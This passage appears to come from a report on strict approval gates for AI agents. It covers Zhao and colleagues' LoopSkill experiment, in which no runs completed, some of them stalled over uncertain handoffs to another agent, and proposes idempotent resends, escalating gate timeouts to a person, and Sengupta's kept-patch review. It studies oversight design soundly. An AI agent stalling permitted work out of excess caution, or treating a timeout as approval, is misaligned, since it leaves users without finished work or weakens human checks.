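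In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, LoopSkill, which ties every approval to an exact patch, completed none of its 19 runs. By the formula used for negative tests, that result is still compatible with a completion rate of up to about 15%.

Three of the runs got stuck because LoopSkill had no confirmation of what had happened to work it had already sent to another agent. It did not resend the work, because that might have started the same job twice. This is the same kind of problem as the payment one, and Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar solution, a send operation that is safe to repeat because it ties each attempt to the original request.

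The experiment didn't measure how much safety LoopSkill gained in return. Zhao and colleagues didn't record how many invalid approvals the system faced, so they can't estimate how often it would accept one. A team that adds a strict gate should measure both how many bad submissions it stops and how many honest ones finish in a reasonable time. If the gate can't reach a decision within its time limit, the case should go to a person, because counting a timeout as approval would give bad submissions another way to pass.

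Sengupta limits what is lost to caution in a different way. When the gate declines an edit to the agent, the system still keeps the best patch the edited agent produced. That patch can then go through its own review, even if the edited agent never goes into use.
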